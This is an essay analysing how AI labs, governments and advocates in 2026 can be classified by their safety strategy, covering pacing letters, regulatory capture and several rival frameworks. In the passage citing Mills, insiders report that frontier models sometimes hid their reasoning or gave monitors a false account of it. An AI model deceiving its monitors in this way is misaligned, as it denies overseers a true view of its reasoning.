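Export controls are meant to hold back China, but they can also restrict the American companies they are supposed to favor. Ramzanali and Lenhart (2026) point out in *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt* that the Commerce Department based its June order against Anthropic on export controls. The White House reportedly pressed OpenAI to limit a release as well, and informal negotiations ended both restrictions within weeks.

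The condition that would end a measure often reveals more about its purpose than the measure itself does. A waiting period serves alignment if it lasts until researchers understand the new model, defense if it lasts until power companies have installed their patches, and coordination if it lasts until rivals have agreed on terms. Amodei wants researchers to study the model during the wait, so his proposal leans toward alignment. But unless a regulator extended it, the wait would end after 60 to 90 days even if the researchers had learned nothing.

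### Companies whose staff disagree

On July 28, 2026, employees of companies that build frontier models published an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier", which Amodei also signed. SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026) reports 1,134 signers that day, from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and smaller labs such as Thinking Machines. By August 2 there were 1,324, including OpenAI's chief scientist, according to the software developer Simon Willison (2026).

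The signers asked the US government to back work with other countries on "the technical and governance tools needed to deliberately pace" automated AI development (quoted in MLex's *Frontier US AI employees call for 'pacing' of development*, 2026). Nolan (2026) explains in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that they wanted a way to slow down if it ever became necessary, but didn't ask anyone to slow down yet. This resembles the request for an off switch from MIRI's governance team. In a statement reproduced in Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*, OpenAI endorsed the letter as a company but expected pacing to be needed only "at some point in the future".

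An engineer who wants to stop tomorrow and an executive who would slow down only in an emergency could both sign this letter. The signatures are therefore good evidence of common ground between competing companies, but they don't show what any signer puts first.

By November, some employees at Anthropic and OpenAI wanted to go much further and stop training new models entirely, according to *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026). More than two dozen people familiar with the companies' internal debates told Mills that many employees no longer believed their companies could safely release their most powerful internal models. They said the best models sometimes hid their reasoning or wrote a false account of it for the people monitoring them. Other insiders thought researchers could fix this.

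Another proposal was to keep the best models inside the companies. This is a form of defense, because it would keep a hacking tool away from criminals. But a company could still use its model to build a successor, and a company racing toward self-improvement might like the proposal for that reason. An Anthropic spokesperson told Mills that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe".

Two dozen anonymous sources can't show how opinion divides among thousands of employees. But researchers have unusual influence, because the best are scarce and some have pay packages worth hundreds of millions of dollars. *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion* (Curi, 2026) reports that employees say they helped move OpenAI from resisting regulation to supporting it. The company backed a transparency bill in Illinois and, at the last moment, an auditing bill in California. OpenAI attributes its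 positions to what it sees in its own technology.

An OpenAI investor told Curi that chief executives have to prioritize safety and embrace regulation to keep their top researchers. If that is right, some costly acts are harder to interpret. A company might delay a model because its leaders think it is dangerous, or because researchers it can't replace would otherwise resign. In the second case, the company would stop delaying models if those researchers left or if researchers became easier to hire. Staff influence also has limits. On October 1, OpenAI fired three employees for allegedly mishandling sensitive information.

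Lab employees who want training to stop don't fit neatly with the halt groups. Those who would stop their own company without any agreement treat alignment as an absolute condition rather than asking for coordination, which makes them more strictly alignment-first than their employers. A company this divided needs one entry for its decision-makers and another for the staff who might overturn their decisions.

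### The same plan under different conditions

An actor can keep the same values and plan but change its behavior when its rivals change theirs. Carlsmith, who now works at Anthropic but writes for himself, gives an example in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*. Two countries can each rush to build superintelligence. The chance of human extinction is 50% if your country builds it and the other doesn't, 60% if the other builds it first, and 10% if neither rushes.

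Carlsmith doesn't put values on the outcomes. Suppose a country values a world that it leads at 1, a world its rival leads at 0.5, a shared world at 0.75 and extinction at 0. If both race, each has an even chance of finishing first. These are the expected values for the country choosing a row:

| | Rival races | Rival holds back |
|---|---|---|
| Race | ½ × 0.5 × 1 + ½ × 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.35 | 0.5 × 1 = 0.50 |
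| Hold back | 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.20 | 0.9 × 0.75 = 0.675 |

Carlsmith thinks the AI race may be closer to a stag hunt than to the prisoner's dilemma people often describe. In a prisoner's dilemma, racing is better whatever the rival does. In a stag hunt, racing is better only if the rival races, and holding back is better if the rival does too. Carlsmith adds that a player who doesn't believe in the danger might race whatever anyone else does.

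With these numbers, holding back is the better choice if the rival is more than 46% likely to hold back too. A government that puts this chance at 40% will race, while another with identical values that puts it at 50% will hold back. An observer would probably classify the first under strategic advantage and the second under coordination-first, although they disagree only slightly about what the rival will do.

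Ryan Greenblatt, the chief scientist of Redwood Research, built a whole scheme around this kind of dependence. According to a published abstract of Greenblatt (2025), *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk*, the right plan depends on how much political will there is and how much time it buys:

- Plan A needs strong international cooperation, which would give researchers about ten years for safety work.
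- In Plan B, the US government secures a lead of one to three years and uses it for safety.
- In Plan C, a leading company spends its own lead of two to nine months on safety.
- Plan D is for a company that hardly cares, where a small team does what it can with limited computing power.

The same person can support all four plans. Greenblatt is also one of the people behind a longer 2026 proposal called Plan A, from the group that wrote the forecast *AI 2027*, according to Mowshowitz's *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*. Someone who had read only that proposal might call him coordination-first, but he might seem alignment-first to anyone who had watched him advise a lab on Plan C.

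Anthropic's six-week delay is what Carlsmith calls "burning a lead", which means slowing down alone without falling behind. He contrasts it with dropping out of the race, which means slowing down even if others pass you. If Anthropic fell six months behind Google, it would have no lead to burn, and it might speed up under its existing plan. Outsiders would think it had abandoned its principles, even though its plan was the same. Its label should therefore include the condition, as in "alignment-first while at or near the frontier".

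### When every lab asks for limits

Until the summer of 2026, asking for a slower pace helped distinguish one lab from another. According to *OpenAI is begging for someone to slow the AI race* (Curi, Mills and Fried, 2026), OpenAI began asking in early September. On September 12, after Amodei's first pacing essay, the four biggest labs endorsed a slower pace within nine hours, Berkowitz reported. On November 30, Anthropic and OpenAI published their proposals within hours of each other, and Hassabis welcomed the British plan for a global pact. *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) quotes Microsoft's Suleyman as saying the same week that "there is no path forward without regulation".

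A statement is useful evidence only if some actors wouldn't make it. Suppose you think a lab is equally likely to be alignment-first or commercial. If 90% of alignment-first labs would call for limits but only 20% of commercial labs would, a call for limits should raise your estimate that the lab is alignment-first from 50% to 82%. Once 80% of commercial labs also call for limits, it should raise your estimate only to 53%.

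Commercial labs had reasons to join in. The break-in at Hugging Face had alarmed the public as well as researchers. Big Democratic victories in the midterms then made safety laws more likely, according to The Business Times' *‘Beyond our control’*. Curi had already found in October that companies saw some regulation as inevitable and were trying to shape the rules instead of simply resisting them. These pressures would have moved sincere and calculating labs in the same direction, so they don't show that the labs were insincere.

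Statements still help classify a lab when they are specific or unpopular. Zuckerberg's rejection of an industry-wide slowdown separates Meta from the others fairly well. Amodei proposed a specific number of days, which a regulator could enforce, while Altman and Brockman proposed a ceiling without a number. But even a precise proposal has little effect on the lab that makes it until somebody acts on it. VandeHei and Allen noted that eleven weeks after Amodei's first essay, there were no new laws and no real enforcement, so no lab had yet had to follow its own proposal.

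### The charge of regulatory capture

In October 2025 David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's science and technology council, accused Anthropic of seeking rules as part of a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". The quote appears in Freedom Bunker's *The Man Who Saw Through Anthropic Before The Rest Of The World* (2026), a partisan account that takes his side. Regulatory capture means that an industry or its biggest companies get the rules written to suit themselves.

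After the November essay, Sacks argued that large labs can absorb fixed costs, "especially when their product is a single model family". If audits, reports and evaluators cost $30 million a year, a lab with $30 billion in revenue would spend 0.1% of it on them, while a startup with $60 million in revenue would have to spend half. He was thinking particularly of the many small models that businesses customize for their own use.

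He also objects to requiring approval before a model is released. In August he compared the idea to the DMV, the American driver-licensing office known for its queues. Waiting for approval hurts a newcomer more than a company that already has a model on sale.

*Why a swift AI pause is unlikely* (Olson, 2026) reports that Sacks and the investor Bill Gurley have argued that a slowdown arranged by the leading labs could freeze their lead. Tough rules might also lead to restrictions on Chinese open-weight models, which some American companies use to save money and protect themselves from the frontier labs. The evaluators may not be neutral either. Critics point out that many safety organizations employ former OpenAI and Anthropic staff and accept free use of the labs' models.

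The charge is most convincing when critics accept that the company is sincere. Another investor, Gavin Baker, thought Amodei was surely sincere but that his proposals "would be good for his business over the long-term". A company that believes it is the most careful developer will honestly want rules that keep careless developers out, and those rules will also protect its profits. Even honest answers from its executives therefore wouldn't settle the question. The worry extends beyond the administration's supporters. Noah (2026), in *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI*, called Trump a fool for saying that no regulation was needed but warned against leaving the solution to Anthropic and OpenAI.

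The labs mainly reply that a company slowing down alone accomplishes little. In his November essay, Amodei wrote that "the only way to ensure universal compliance is to mandate it in law". A company worried about AI's risks would ask for a law that binds everyone, but so would one seeking regulatory capture, so the request alone doesn't show which motive a company has. Sacks's challenge to the labs to slow down without Washington's permission is fair up to a point, but a lab that accepted it would only be overtaken by its rivals.

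A law limited to frontier models would spare most of the small models Sacks mentions from its fixed costs. But safety advocates also worry about small models, which people can download and strip of their safeguards. The more small models a law covers, the stronger the argument about fixed costs becomes.

Amodei's position on liability is harder to explain as regulatory capture. In passages of his essay quoted by Mowshowitz, he argues that obeying an AI law shouldn't protect a company from being sued. He also wants states to remain free to pass stricter safety rules in most areas. A company trying to capture its regulator would normally want a single set of national rules and immunity for anyone who follows them.

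Other evidence is less flattering to Anthropic. According to Willison, the company didn't sign an open letter defending open-weight models. It said it had never advocated banning them, but called for a crackdown on industrial-scale distillation, in which a developer trains a model on a stronger model's answers. A crackdown would slow careless imitators and also protect Anthropic's sales. Tom's Hardware's *Frontier AI employees alarmed* claims that a safety bill Anthropic proposed would apply only when 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage were at stake. If so, the bill might restrict the company very little, but the figures may only define which disasters a developer has to guard against, as they do in California's law.

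Three observations could help to separate the two explanations:

| Observation | A company seeking capture | A company worried about safety | Anthropic by November 30, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts a cost when no rival follows | Only if a better reputation repays it | Yes, at least while it can stay near the frontier | Delayed its next model by six weeks |
| Supports rules that bind itself most | Prefers rules that cost every developer the same | Prefers rules that tighten as models become more capable | Unclear for the waiting period |
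| Accepts liability | Wants compliance to count as a defense in court | Doesn't ask for immunity | Rejects immunity, but only in an essay |

The effect of the waiting period is unclear because it depends on what triggers the wait. Suppose one lab is three months ahead of another. If both have to wait 90 days after every large advance, the leader stays three months ahead, as Sacks and Gurley fear. If only models above a fixed level of capability trigger the wait, the leader reaches that level first and has to wait 90 days while the other lab catches up. Anthropic is one of the leaders, so its support for a fixed threshold would be good evidence against capture.

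Anthropic's record fits genuine worry somewhat better than capture, mainly because of the delay. Its position on liability would be much stronger evidence if it lobbied against a bill that offered labs immunity in exchange for audits. There is less to judge in OpenAI's case because its ceiling has no number, so nobody can tell whom it would bind.

### Three rival schemes

If these problems come from the choice of categories, another set might do better. The simplest alternative comes from Max Tegmark, a physicist who co-founded the Future of Life Institute. *Which side of the AI safety community are you in?* (Tegmark, 2025) divides people concerned about AI safety into two camps. Camp A wants to race to superintelligence safely, usually because its members believe someone will build it anyway. Camp B doesn't want anyone to race. Tegmark says he invited the chief executives of all the American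 frontier labs to sign the institute's October 2025 statement against superintelligence, and none did.

Tegmark expects Camp A to favor self-regulation and voluntary commitments, and Camp B to favor binding safety standards like those for medicines. One commenter on his post fits neither camp. This person wants a serious attempt at global coordination, and safety work in case that fails, but doesn't think a relatively responsible developer should stop alone. *Plan 1 and Plan 2*, a reply, calls the two-camp framing counterproductive.

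In *Paths and waystations in AI safety*, Carlsmith describes three things a civilization needs to survive the development of AI. Safety progress is the ability to develop new levels of capability safely, risk evaluation is the ability to track and forecast how dangerous a development is, and capability restraint is the ability to hold back when necessary. He compares AI development to exploring a dark cave full of poisonous slime. Safety progress is a lamp that melts the slime, risk evaluation is a flashlight, and capability restraint is the ability to stand still until the path is clear.

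Embedded evaluators have no obvious place among the three strategies, but they fit clearly under risk evaluation in Carlsmith's scheme. However, he counts hardening the world against rogue AI as safety progress, which puts alignment and much of defense in the same category. Sorting actors with his scheme also means asking which factor each relies on most, and he didn't design it for that.

He also discusses milestones on the way to safety, which separate actors better than his three factors do. OpenAI's former superalignment team and MIRI's leaders both wanted superintelligence to be aligned, but they disagreed about whether AI or people should do the work. The OpenAI team was aiming for an automated alignment researcher. MIRI's leaders, according to the organization's January 2024 strategy update, favored a global pause followed by improving human intelligence, so that smarter people could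 then solve alignment.

The table applies all three schemes to six actors. The placements are judgments based on the evidence in earlier sections.

| Actor | Label so far | Tegmark's camps | Carlsmith's factors | Greenblatt's plans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Alignment-first | A | Safety progress, then risk evaluation | C, while asking for more political will |
| OpenAI | Alignment-first, low confidence in conduct | A | Safety progress | D in 2024, closer to C in 2026 |
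| Meta | Commercial | A | Safety progress | Unclear |
| MIRI | Coordination-first | B | Capability restraint | A |
| Buterin | Defense-first | Closer to B | Safety progress, by hardening the world | None |
| US government | Strategic advantage | A | None | Could make B possible, but hasn't |

The existing labels were based on what these actors did, so they can't be credited with predicting it. The events of autumn 2026 are a fairer test of the three rival schemes, which came before them.

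Tegmark's camps correctly predict that Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta would go on building and that MIRI would campaign against it. They also fit the US government, which promised not to slow AI development and settled for a voluntary accord. But by November, being in Camp A no longer predicted opposition to binding rules. Anthropic had asked Congress for a regulator that could stop its own training runs, and OpenAI had supported state bills on transparency and auditing. The camps also don't help much in classifying Buterin, who spent his money on vaccines and clean air instead of joining either side.

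Carlsmith's factors predict the least, but he designed them for another purpose. They group Anthropic, Meta and Buterin together, although Anthropic delayed a training run, Meta argued against a common slowdown and Buterin doesn't train frontier models. The factors are better for describing single acts than for classifying the people and organizations behind them.

Greenblatt's plans work best for classifying the labs, which are the hardest actors to tell apart. They explain why OpenAI's alignment team was short of computing power in 2024, yet the company delayed its largest training run for safety reasons two years later. By then, a serious accident and pressure from staff had made the company more willing to make sacrifices for safety. The plans also explain why Anthropic would both slow down alone and ask for a law, since Plan C is what a worried company does while it waits for something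 better. Even Anthropic has carried out only part of Plan C, because its six weeks are less than the two to nine months the plan calls for. The plans are worse at explaining why the US government prefers strategic advantage, because they treat political will as a circumstance rather than a choice.

The three strategies plus strategic advantage are still more useful for governments and campaign groups. For labs, I would replace the single label with the plan a lab is following and the conditions under which it would switch. We could then make forecasts that a label doesn't allow. For example, if Congress passed Amodei's waiting period, Anthropic and OpenAI should both move from Plan C toward Plan B, even if one of them had asked for the law only to protect its lead.
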